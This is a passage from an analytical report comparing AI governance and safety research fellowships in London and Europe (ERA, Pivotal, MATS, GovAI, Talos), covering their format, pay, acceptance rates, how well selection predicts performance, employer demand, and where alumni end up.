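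Hausenloy and Dennis then look for an existing international institution that could serve as a template, and conclude that none would work without major changes. The proposals they examined would be hard to enforce, too slow or a poor fit for the technology. They note that a few companies, mostly American, have most of the expertise and computing power. They therefore argue that the UN could not act as a technical regulator in the near future and should instead use its ability to bring countries together, agree on norms and give poorer states a say.

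Their eight recommendations include international consultations on how much risk from AI is acceptable, outside scrutiny of companies' safety plans, and private settings where developers can share knowledge with regulators. They also want the UN to call for a halt to dangerous research and to help low- and middle-income countries take part in decisions and share the benefits.

The main conclusion is suitably modest and follows from the point about expertise. Some of the recommendations are harder to reconcile with that point. The UN can't judge whether a safety plan is any good, or which research is dangerous, without the technical staff that Hausenloy and Dennis say it lacks. They propose starting with norms and building technical capacity in the meantime. But they also observe that governments and international bodies had already tried principles and guidelines, with limited results. They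 needed to explain why norms agreed at the UN would work better, especially when regulators would be learning from the companies they regulate.

It is still a good example of what a short fellowship can produce. Eight weeks was enough to bring order to a confused debate and give a particular UN body something it could use, though not to test whether the ideas would work. Dennis, who had recently moved into AI, also used the time to learn the subject.

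However, Dennis had already been an American diplomat in El Salvador and had worked on strategic planning in the UN Secretary-General's office, according to *Claire Dennis*, an OECD profile from just before the fellowship. ERA's current account of her career omits both jobs and mentions the UN and the American government only as places where she looked for opportunities after the fellowship. This makes the fellowship seem more of a turning point than it probably was.

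After Cambridge she became a Research Scholar at GovAI and studied how countries could share the benefits of AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis*. She also became a non-resident senior adviser at the centre that published her paper, according to United Nations University's *Claire Dennis*. The adviser post is the clearest sign that the project itself helped her, since it came from the same institution and concerned the same subject. Her earlier career would have given her many of the other opportunities anyway.

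### The alumni list and the missing evaluation

ERA has supported more than 200 fellows across its programmes, up from just over 60 by the end of summer 2023, according to ERA (2023). Its alumni page lists 27 who work on risks from frontier AI, including four at GovAI and three at the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are at RAND, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, which is ERA's main funder.

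The 27 work at impressive places, but ERA chose them because they work in the field. They make up less than 14% of all fellows, and ERA gives no figure for the rest, who may be doing equally relevant work, studying for a degree or working in something else. ERA also doesn't seem to update the list regularly. It lists Dennis under GovAI, although her profile higher up the same page has her at Microsoft.

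The only overall estimate of what alumni went on to do is from 2023, when ERA guessed that about 80% of its alumni were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including about 60% in direct research. It based this on "some personal contact and rough googling", and said its confidence was low because it lacked evidence. Most of the alumni were still studying, so it was too early to know what careers they would have. The figures also cover fellows in every subject, and ERA has changed the programme a great deal since then.

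In the same document, ERA promised to share more rigorous measures in a later post on its impact. When it later published its alumni stories, it said only that it "might" release the evaluation, and none appears to be public. In 2025 it was recruiting a manager whose duties included developing ways to measure the programme's effectiveness, according to ERA's *Programme Manager / Director*. Measuring this well would be easier if ERA still has the 2023 scores, because it could follow up the 49 people it interviewed and turned down as well as the 31 it accepted.

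## Pivotal and MATS: mixed technical and policy fellowships in London

Two other research fellowships in London accept people who want to work on AI policy, but put them in cohorts with machine learning researchers. The Pivotal Research Fellowship runs entirely in London. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, has offices in London and in Berkeley, California, where most of its fellows work. Both ask applicants to choose the mentors they want to work with, so a policy fellow's project depends heavily on which mentors have signed up that season.

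### Pivotal's Swiss origins

Pivotal was once called CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, and people used to confuse it with CERI in Cambridge. It began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*. In 2024 it changed its name and held its fourth fellowship in London, from 1 July to 30 August. Pivotal Research (2024) invited applicants to work on technical AI safety, AI governance, or biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

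Like ERA, Pivotal has since made AI its main subject without giving up biology. Its AI fellowship still accepts projects on biological risks that AI makes worse. In summer 2026, Pivotal also ran a separate nine-week fellowship on defences against biological threats, according to tobias h, one of its organisers.

Pivotal also shares a funder with the other programmes. Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $286,500 for CHERI's summer fellowship. It then gave CHF 354,860, about $396,000 at the time, for the 2024 edition, according to its *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024*. Open Philanthropy described the fellows as students, but Pivotal now pays senior fellows at a higher rate, so it evidently expects some people with more experience.

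### Nine weeks at a shared office

Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship ran from 29 June to 28 August at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. Each fellow worked on one project, met weekly with an outside mentor and got weekly help from a research manager. Mentors came from organisations including Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, GovAI and Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Pivotal expected about 25 fellows.

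Fellows usually write a paper or policy brief and keep ownership of their research. Most produce 10 to 20 pages, according to Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

Ordinary fellows received £6,000 and senior fellows £8,000, up from a single rate of £5,000 in 2025. Pivotal Research also paid for travel and weekday meals, and gave £2,000 towards housing to fellows who did not already live in London. The basic stipend comes to about £670 a week, a third less than at GovAI or ERA. For someone moving to London, the housing money raises it to about £890, much closer to what those two programmes pay.

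Pivotal is about to change its format considerably. Its next fellowship starts on 18 January and offers more than 15 weeks of funded research, so it will last until at least May. GovAI and ERA start their winter fellowships on the same day and MATS starts a day later, so anyone with offers from more than one will have to choose between them.

### Selection by mentor

Pivotal used to choose its fellows first and find mentors for them afterwards. In March 2025, *Applications Open* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) announced a "mentor-first" model, in which Pivotal publishes a list of mentors and their research interests, and applicants apply to one or more mentors. Pivotal now tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

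For summer 2026 the process had four steps:

1. A main form, which Pivotal expected to take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.
2. A short video interview for shortlisted candidates.
3. A work task specific to the mentor.
4. A personal interview.

The model benefits the mentor, who gets someone interested in their work, and the work task can test the skills the project needs. It is less suitable for an applicant who arrives with their own question. GovAI lets its fellows choose a question after they start, whereas a Pivotal applicant first has to find a mentor with close enough interests.

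It also means that a policy applicant's chances depend on how many mentors want governance fellows and how many other people apply to the same mentors. Pivotal does not appear to publish either number.

Pivotal Research reports an overall acceptance rate of around 3%. It doesn't give the number of applications alongside this figure, but a cohort of 25 at that rate would imply roughly 800. If each applicant spent an hour and a half on the form and one mentor's questions, applicants would collectively spend about 50 hours for every place filled, before any interviews.

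Pivotal shortened its application form for the summer 2026 round and published a calculator to help people decide whether to apply, based on their chance of success, the value of a place and the time an application takes. The calculator is a sensible idea, but its result depends mostly on applicants' guesses about their own chances, and newcomers have little basis for guessing. Pivotal also has an interest in receiving more applications, and offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate.

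### What Pivotal reports about its alumni

By April 2026, Pivotal had 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It says some later worked at policy groups, including GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and SaferAI, which also hosts Talos fellows. Others went to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind or doctoral programmes, and a handful founded organisations. *Inside Pivotal*, by Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact, also lists MATS and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

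These names show that a Pivotal fellow can get into AI policy, but not how often it happens. Pivotal doesn't say how many fellows went to each employer, and it doesn't separate governance fellows from technical ones. Some destinations are also temporary. MATS and the Anthropic programme on Pivotal's list are themselves fellowships, so a person could appear as a success for Pivotal and still be looking for a first permanent job.

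After the nine weeks, Pivotal fellows with strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentorship and office space. In November 2025, Häberli and Tilman (2025) reported in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on extensions. In April 2026, Pivotal reported that it had accepted about 90% of extension applications in its latest cohort. The 90% figure excludes fellows who did not apply, and the 70% figure may too.

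An extension helps fellows because six months is long enough to finish a serious paper and look for work without rushing. But Pivotal pays for extensions and decides who gets them, so a high extension rate reflects its budget and its opinion of its fellows more than demand from employers. A policy fellow would learn more from how many extended fellows had a job in the field when their extension ended.

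Fellows rate Pivotal's programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal warns that satisfaction scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

### Governance work at MATS

MATS is much larger and mostly technical. Its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki, which also mentions work on policy and strategy, technical governance and compute governance. MATS does not appear to publish how many of the 120 did governance projects, or how many worked in London.

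The autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks and finished on 4 December. MATS (2026) offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. The monthly stipend was about the same as in the summer, but the computing budget had roughly doubled. That budget matters far more to someone running experiments on AI models than to someone writing a policy memo.

| | Pivotal, summer 2026 | MATS, autumn 2026 |
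|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Location | London | Mostly Berkeley, some in London |
| Pay | £6,000 or £8,000 in total | $5,000 a month |
| Housing | £2,000 for people from outside London | Provided |
| Possible extension | Up to 6 months | 6 to 12 months |

MATS matches all fellows, including those in governance, with mentors in two stages. Candidates first apply to one or more broad tracks, which include Policy & Governance and Strategy & Forecasting. Those who advance then choose any number of streams within a track, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, candidates may have to do an interview, a work test or a coding assessment, or submit writing samples. MATS forbids them to use AI to write any part of an application unless a test explicitly allows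 it.

One stream offered in autumn 2026 was for forecasting and governance projects that build on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. A fellow could write further scenarios or study how to influence the important decisions in the original one. The mentors would discuss project ideas with the fellow at the start, meet weekly, and keep in frequent contact by online chat.

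Talos fellows have worked on similar scenarios at the Centre for Future Generations, whose public affairs staff can take the results to officials. A MATS fellow gets closer supervision from forecasting specialists, but may have to rely on the mentor's contacts to reach officials.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. A policy applicant might avoid the coding test, but the stream questions took most of the time, so applying to every stream, though allowed, may be impractical.

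MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue after the main programme on an extension of 6 to 12 months. It has also reported accepting roughly 80% of those who apply for an extension. If both figures describe similar cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply to stay, and the ten-week programme works more like a trial period for a research post of up to a year.

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, but it gives no separate figure for governance fellows. The 80% is a poor guide to a policy fellow's prospects because technical researchers can join AI companies as well as research groups.

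### The London office

Fellows usually choose MATS's London office because their mentor works there or because they prefer to be in Britain. Only a few mentors were in the UK in summer 2026, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. A policy applicant's choice of mentor may therefore determine where they work. Someone who wants to work on British or European policy could end up with an American mentor in Berkeley, far from the officials they hope to advise.

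MATS arranges American visas for fellows in Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. It presents London as a fallback for people who can't get an American visa, but this helps only those who already have the right to work in Britain. Most EU citizens have needed a visa to work there since Brexit, so GovAI, which sponsors visas for its fellows, is a more practical option for them. Talos is too, if they want a career in Brussels.

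The London base may become more important. MATS says its winter 2027 cohort, from 19 January to 10 April, will be based primarily in both cities, but it has not announced how many places each will have.

### Policy fellows among technical researchers

The most distinctive policy work in these programmes is technical AI governance, which Pivotal lists separately from ordinary governance and policy. Export controls on AI chips are one example. A government has to define the restricted chips by something measurable, such as how fast they calculate, and a manufacturer may then redesign a chip to fall just under the limit. To suggest a better rule, a fellow needs to know which properties matter for training a large model and which are easy to change.

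Model evaluation raises the same kind of problem. A law can require developers to test for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to decide which tests count, how hard testers should try to bring out an ability, and what result should delay a release. A lawyer can draft the requirement without knowing any of this, but it may be useless. At LISA or the MATS office, that lawyer can ask a colleague who builds such tests, and an informal conversation might catch a mistake that would embarrass a think tank in front of the AI Office.

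The drawback is that fellows have less contact with the people who make laws. Pivotal and MATS describe mentor meetings, research workshops, and talks or question sessions with experts, rather than the Brussels meetings and placements that Talos offers. A mentor at the AI Security Institute can explain what the British government needs, but a fellow could finish a good project with one of its scientists without learning how a bill gets through Parliament.

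The choice of projects also reflects what researchers find interesting. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, Pivotal and two other programmes, and describes such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Mentors are betting that a subject will matter and that a newcomer can make progress on it in a few months. Their judgement is probably better than a newcomer's, but their lists may not include the question a ministry needs answered this spring.

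The better kind of fellowship depends on what the applicant lacks. Someone who has worked in a parliament but can't explain how developers test a model would learn a great deal at Pivotal or MATS. MATS seems to want such people, since it lists US-China relations and nuclear policy among the relevant backgrounds. A computer scientist with no experience of government would probably gain more from a placement in Brussels, if they can get one.

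## How selective the programmes are, and whether they select what employers need

GovAI accepts about one in 220 applications to its fellowship, while MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. Some of that gap comes from differences in how the programmes count. The MATS figures are from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions records. This analysis is also the best public evidence on whether a fellowship's tests pick the right people.

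The European Commission's entry programme, the Blue Book traineeship, is a useful benchmark from outside the field. It receives around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places in the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and 14 EU agencies and bodies, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts new inclusive traineeship rules opening it vocational education and training* (2026).

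| Programme and round | Taken | Applied | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2025 | 81 fellows | 18,000 applications | 0.45% | GovAI |
| Talos, spring 2025 | 20 fellows | Nearly 1,000 applications | About 2% | Mason-Williams for fellows, Talos Network for applications |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | About 25 fellows expected | Not published | Around 3% | Pivotal Research |
| ERA, 2023 | 31 fellows | 631 applications from 556 people | 4.9% of applications, 5.6% of people | ERA |
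| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 offers | 2,203 people | 5.4% | MATS |
| Blue Book, per year | Nearly 2,000 places | Around 36,000 applications | About 5.5% | European Commission |

Per application, Talos was more than twice as selective as the European Commission's Blue Book traineeship, and GovAI was about twelve times as selective. ERA in 2023 was roughly as selective as the Blue Book. A newcomer who wants to work in Brussels may therefore have a better chance of getting a Commission traineeship than a Talos fellowship, though the Blue Book covers every area of EU work and a trainee may never deal with AI.

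### Why the rates don't compare directly

ERA has two rates because some people applied under more than one subject. The MATS analysis removed duplicates, so its figure refers to people. GovAI reports only applications. According to the European Commission's *Calendar*, candidates can apply once per session for each type of traineeship, administrative or translation. There are two sessions a year, so one person could account for four of the 36,000 applications.

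GovAI's figure also combines London with Washington. The MATS figure combines London with Berkeley, and policy fellows with a much larger number of technical fellows, so it does not give policy applicants the rate for policy places alone. Figures for MATS's separate tracks would not quite give it either because, as MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* points out, applicants could choose several tracks and were counted in each.

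A short application form also lowers the acceptance rate, because it attracts people who would never have finished a long one. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage but about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Some of the difference is presumably due to people who gave up, so the higher figure is more relevant to anyone prepared to finish. Talos's form takes less than an hour and Pivotal shortened its own this year, so both probably get more casual applications than ERA did in 2023.

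The programmes also differ in what counts as getting in. The MATS numerator is the number of offers, some of which people may have declined, and about 63 more applicants were on a waiting list. Blue Book candidates who pass preselection only enter a database, according to EfVET's *European Commission opens Blue Book traineeships to VET graduates*. They still have to compete for a post, and they can refuse an offer. A successful Talos applicant may still end up without a placement, so the chance of getting one, which is what most applicants want, is below the 2% in the table.

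Pivotal's rate is the least certain because it isn't based on a published count. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, a post for Pivotal's applicants, gave a slightly higher estimate before the applications were in. A commenter there, replying for Pivotal, guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had hardly changed for about two years because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

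The figures from GovAI and MATS fit that guess fairly well. Their acceptance rates fell steeply earlier. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, and GovAI's rate was still 3.6% in 2023.

### What applicants spend

Most of the time spent on applications is spent by people who do not get a place. Seventeen of ERA's 2023 fellows reported spending an average of 6.8 hours on its form, with answers ranging from one hour to twenty. If all 631 applications took that long on average, they took about 4,300 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work. That is nearly 140 hours for every place on an eight-week fellowship.

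This is a rough upper estimate because the survey covered only fellows, who may have spent longer on their applications than most applicants did. People who applied under two subjects could also reuse some of their answers. If the 600 unsuccessful applications took the two hours each that ERA had asked for, the total would be about 1,400 hours. But weaker applicants may have taken longer than fellows to complete the form. Neither total includes people who started the form and abandoned it.

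Even if each of GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025 took only an hour, they would add up to about ten years of work. Some of this effort carries over to other programmes. yeedrag, who spent 22 hours applying to MATS, recommends taking care over its general form because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can largely copy their answers.

Pivotal's calculator estimates how much applying is worth to an applicant. It multiplies the chance of success by the net value of a place, adds £10 for what the applicant learns by applying, and subtracts the cost of their time. In one example, an undergraduate puts their chance at 2% and would otherwise earn £3,000 that summer. The place is worth £7,500 in money, and they value the contacts, experience and good they might do at another £8,000. Subtracting the £3,000 leaves a net value of £12,500, and 2% of that is £250. After adding the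 £10 and subtracting £80 for four hours at £20 an hour, applying is worth about £180 to them.

Under the same assumptions, the student would break even at a chance of about 0.56%, which is close to GovAI's acceptance rate. But this figure depends heavily on the £8,000, which applicants have to guess.

One discouraged applicant replied that the calculator was too optimistic. A job-hunter usually gives up time for another application rather than a free evening, and the other job may offer better odds and an interview to learn from. The applicant also suspected that a few people have a good chance and most have almost none. If so, the average rate is misleading for nearly everyone. Pivotal replied that the hours spent applying matter far less than how people would otherwise spend the months of the fellowship, which is true for those who get in.

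The calculation is also different for the field as a whole, because another application does not create another place. A successful applicant's gain is mostly someone else's loss, so the extra hours are worthwhile for the field only if they help a programme choose better fellows.

### A low rate doesn't show that a programme chooses well

A programme that chose fellows at random could match GovAI's acceptance rate if enough people applied. To show that its selection works, a programme would have to show that the people it ranks highly go on to do better work than those it ranks lower. The MATS analysis is a serious attempt to test this, and its results are discouraging.

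MATS used a timed coding test in several rounds. Given one applicant who got in and one who didn't, the successful one had the higher score roughly 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the scores had almost no relation to the ratings that mentors later gave them, and this held in three cohorts. Everything in the application taken together explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. (The summary gives "at most ~25%", which doesn't match the middle figure.)

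Some of this is unavoidable because mentors, like ERA's interviewers, see only people who have already done well on the application. A test may therefore help programmes turn away the weakest applicants without helping them choose among the strongest. Mentors' ratings are also crude. A mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, so the separate scores mostly reflected one general impression.

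The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four successive cohorts, even though MATS changed its review process. According to the analysis, better selection alone is unlikely to raise quality very much. The steady ratings seem to conflict with *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, which lists mentor ratings among the measures that have "consistently increased". The two sources may cover different years, or mentors may expect more as the general standard rises.

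References from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than other references did. Having one was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. Giving these references more weight may be a sensible way to use trustworthy referees, but it favours applicants who already know someone in the field.

Most of the evidence concerns technical researchers, so it may not apply to a policy programme that relies on essays and a writing test. Writing a memo in a work test resembles a policy analyst's job more closely than solving a coding puzzle resembles research. Talos Network, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal do not appear to have published a comparable study. Without one, a low acceptance rate mainly measures how many people want to do this work.

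Even a test that predicts good research would be of limited use if employers are short of something else. There are three common accounts of what employers lack, and how the programmes should choose and train people depends on which is right.

### Plenty of beginners, too few people to supervise them

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Their main complaint, especially at technical organisations, was that they had too few senior people to supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners well, so organisations with money to hire still turned promising people away. They preferred candidates who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately.

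Because a bad hire is so damaging to them, these employers relied above all on having worked with someone, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Degrees, interviews and even publications counted for less. This is a good argument for fellowships, which let established people watch newcomers work. But some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials that would let them assess four or five times as many people, even though these would produce less finished research.

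On the policy side, the main shortage was people who understood policy and had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how a legislature differs from an executive, or how officials make rules. Employers also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, work with those who disagreed with them, and accept a partial win. They thought learning this required experience or mentoring, not just reading.

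A written application is a poor test of most of these abilities. It can show whether someone explains things clearly, but not whether they can keep a coalition together after losing a vote on an amendment. Talos's interview questions about specific technology policy situations are a somewhat better test, though candidates may find it easier to describe good behaviour than to practise it.

For governance, Teichman recommended placing people directly in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies. He reports that this is far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. That favours Talos's placements over the usual format at GovAI or in Cambridge. GovAI's secondments would also fit his recommendation, but they are for its scholars and staff.

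The interviews are weaker evidence on policy than on technical research. Teichman writes that fewer of them concerned governance but does not say how many, and describes the result as a collection of impressions. The government examples are American. MATS runs a fellowship itself, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are a crucial route to a job. A reader who asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

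Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* reports similar evidence from Europe, where hosts complain of a shortage of senior people. The Policy Leaders Programme pays experienced fellows about 50% more per month than a junior placement costs, which is a small premium if the hosts are right.

Programmes still have reason to take beginners, since today's juniors are the only source of home-grown managers in five years. But the employers Teichman interviewed expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, while judgement and the ability to deal with people would become more valuable. Programmes that select beginners for their ability to carry out someone else's research plan may be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarcer.

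### Too few ways into European policy

Talos Network begins its case for more European fellowships by arguing that the EU is the first large jurisdiction to put comprehensive, binding rules for frontier AI into practice and needs people who can draft and enforce them. Employers in the 80,000 Hours survey reported a similar shortage.

Programmes elsewhere are unlikely to fill this gap. GovAI planned to expand its training mainly in the United States in 2026, with a larger fellowship in Washington and a part-time remote course open to congressional and executive-branch staff and think tank researchers. An earlier run of the course lasted twelve weeks and had 16 graduates. A similar course for officials in Brussels and national capitals would be an obvious way to reach people who already know how government works, and they would not have to leave their jobs.

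Europe already has a large entry route in the Blue Book traineeship, through which the EU institutions take nearly 2,000 people a year, about forty times as many as Talos trains. It still lacks a route that teaches people about advanced AI and leads to work on it. For some applicants the cheapest solution might be to combine a Blue Book traineeship with an online AI safety course, although trainees have no guarantee of working in the right department.

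Advertised vacancies are another measure of demand. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security. About 24% called for policy skills, more than called for software engineering. But of the 386 posts in public institutions, 215 were at the UK's AI Security Institute, and most of the rest were in Britain or the United States, with only a few in the EU institutions or member states.

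Those few European posts could mean that Europe has little work for more fellows, or that European governments advertise on their own websites, where an English-language careers charity does not look. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because the Commission's AI Office was adding dozens of staff in the summer of 2026. Talos Network cannot tell from either explanation how many graduates Brussels can absorb each year.

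Places at host organisations may be a tighter limit than places on the course. Talos Network already has far more applicants than it can take, and a host must find someone senior to supervise each fellow, even when Talos pays. More money for placements would help until hosts ran out of supervisors. The problem described in the MATS interviews would then reappear.

### Fellowships for researchers, jobs for organisers and communicators

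Chris Clay spent about 30 hours looking into how people enter the field for *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (Clay, 2025). He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of them accepted more than 2% of applicants. The leaders he consulted broadly agreed that the field needed non-researchers more urgently than researchers. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism most valued leadership, policy expertise and skill in dealing with the media.

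Clay's main argument is that research fellowships admit people who are exceptionally good at research, but some of them later move into advocacy, policy or management, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly missed a research place might have been outstanding at government work but never got a start. A fellowship also serves as proof of commitment to the field, so according to Clay, a researcher who moves into management has an advantage over an experienced manager from a technology company.

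People who had hired for such jobs disagreed in the comments. One would choose the researcher, who could learn to manage, over a manager who might never learn enough about the technology to set priorities. A former civil servant had seen the same thing in government. Another commenter pointed out that expertise in government is more than a form of communication, and that people were already working hard to train for it.

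These objections are strong for someone who will lead technical researchers, but much weaker for someone who will organise a conference, brief journalists or persuade a member of the European Parliament to back an amendment. People doing that work need to understand roughly what a dangerous model could do, but they don't need to be able to train one.

One reason few programmes cater for operations work is that a beginner who mishandles contracts or an important event can do real damage to a small organisation, whereas a poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Clay had heard that organisations were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff for this reason. Programmes for this work may therefore have to take people who already learned it elsewhere, as GovAI's Applied Track largely does. Clay's count of three predates that track.

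The job board gives Clay partial support. 80,000 Hours tagged each of the 3,654 posts with the main skills it required, and a post could have several tags:

| Skill | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Operations | 702 | 19% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Outreach | 253 | 7% |

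Research jobs are by far the largest group, and programmes that train researchers prepare people for them. Research training is especially relevant to policy work, since 414 of the 890 policy posts (47%) also asked for research. Someone who leaves GovAI or Cambridge with a good paper can show those employers evidence of that skill.

However, most posts did not have the research tag. Of the 349 leadership posts, such as director or head of department, fewer than 9% called for research, while 52% called for management and about a third each for operations and policy. Outreach was rare overall but appeared in 21% of the 440 posts at non-governmental organisations, the kind of employer that takes most Talos fellows. A policy fellowship that selects for writing and analysis serves people well in their first job, but less well if they later move into leadership.

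Advertisements show which skills employers want, but not how hard those skills are to find. Research could be both the most wanted skill and the easiest to find, and a job that stays open for months may appear only once. Employers fill many senior posts privately, which would make experienced managers look less sought-after than they are. The operations figure is probably too high, because until mid-2024 the tag also covered strategy. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list based on its own view of what does the most good.

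### Where the three accounts agree and where they part

All three are consistent with there being many able beginners who want to do research. They also point to a shortage of people who understand both AI and government. The MATS interviews indicated this for policy jobs in general, Talos Network reports it for Europe, and policy expertise ranked near the top in the survey Clay cites. Teichman also found growing demand, particularly in governance, for people who manage projects and turn technical work into action, which is similar to Clay's complaint.

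The disagreement is over what to do about it. If supervision is the bottleneck, another cohort of 20 beginners mostly adds applicants for the same jobs, and the money would do more good bringing in experienced people. Talos Network's answer is to train beginners and bring in experienced people, assuming Brussels can still absorb more juniors. Clay would keep the entry-level places but give more of them to organisers, advocates and future founders. The commenters who hire people would rather train researchers to do some of those jobs.

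For policy groups in Europe, the evidence seems to favour experienced people and direct placements over additional short research projects. But that evidence relies heavily on an unknown number of governance interviews and on what Talos Network says its hosts have told it. Hosts could help by publishing how many applicants for each vacancy they considered good enough to hire. If a junior analyst post in Brussels attracts fifteen such people and a head of operations post attracts none, another junior fellowship is probably the wrong thing to fund.

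## Where alumni end up, and how much the fellowships changed

Employers don't publish how many good applicants they turn away, so the best evidence of whether the field has room for more fellows is what past fellows did next. Chris Clay, who thinks the field offers too little to people who aren't researchers, gathered the largest public collection of their careers for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*

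### Clay's 647 profiles

Clay went through LinkedIn profiles by hand to find people who listed one of nine fellowships that could plausibly lead straight to a job. The nine were Talos, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, MATS, the research programmes at IAPS, Apart and PIBBSS, and Tarbell's fellowship for journalists. Clay then noted which other AI safety fellowships each person had done.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another one before | Did another one after | Before, after or both |
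|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 62 | 18% (11 people) | 19% (12 people) | 32% (20 people) |
| ERA | 84 | 10% (8 people) | 20% (17 people) | 30% (25 people) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 12% (8 people) | 15% (10 people) | 25% (17 people) |
| GovAI | 118 | 13% (15 people) | 10% (12 people) | 20% (24 people) |
| All nine | 647 | 12% (80 people) | 11% (72 people) | 21% (139 people) |

A few people did one fellowship before and another after, so the "before" and "after" columns can add up to more than the last column.

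Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that MATS reports 446 alumni, while Clay found 218. The missing people could skew the results in either direction, because someone who has left the field may drop the fellowship from their profile, and so may someone senior who wants fewer messages from strangers. People are also less likely to list a minor programme than a prestigious one, so Clay probably missed some earlier training. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to do another, which makes the figures in the "after" column too low.

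ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. Clay calls ERA a feeder for other programmes and finds this surprising, because ERA is about as competitive as most of them. But ERA long aimed mainly at students and people early in their careers, which makes the pattern less surprising.

Clay also counted how often people had moved directly from one programme to another, in either direction. There were 13 such moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, seven between GovAI and Talos, and four between GovAI and Pivotal. The exact numbers are doubtful, because Clay recorded only four of the 12 IAPS fellows as having done any other fellowship, which doesn't quite fit with nine moves between GovAI and IAPS. But of these programmes, GovAI clearly shares fellows with the others most often.

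### Is a second fellowship a waste?

Clay thought it was inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader compared these fellows to students who do several internships before they graduate. Another thought that some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

The length of the programmes supports these readers' view. Someone who does ten weeks at ERA and twelve at GovAI has had about five months of training. A Talos fellow who takes the online course and then a six-month placement has had about eight months, but counts as having done one fellowship. Two short research fellowships, with different supervisors and projects, are a reasonable way to start a career in a subject that few universities teach.

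A repeat fellow still takes a place that a newcomer could have had, and GovAI receives around 200 applications for each place. Another reader wondered how many people return mainly for the money. A grant to finish a paper or look for work would suit those people better and would cost less than another round of seminars and supervision.

The pattern is more worrying at Talos, because a placement is supposed to lead directly to a job. Twelve of the 62 Talos fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Some may never have had a placement, and others may have wanted research experience after months of policy work. It would help to know what they did next. If most had a job within a few months of finishing the second fellowship, their transition was slow but normal, whereas if many went on to a third, the programmes are partly a place to wait for a job.

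Repeat fellowships also make the programmes' alumni figures overlap. Catherine Brewer, who did the Cambridge fellowship and then GovAI's, appears on ERA's alumni page and would also count as a success for GovAI. Adding up the programmes' figures would therefore overstate how many people they have brought into the field.

### Which employers the programmes mention

Clay made a quick estimate that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged what counted without a formal definition, and warns against treating the estimate as a firm result.

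In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked for the companies that build the most advanced models, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. The 30 could include people whose work doesn't make AI more powerful. For example, a GovAI fellow who joined a company's policy team could be among them, and would probably count as a success for GovAI.

The programmes' own pages name employers but rarely say how many alumni each one hired:

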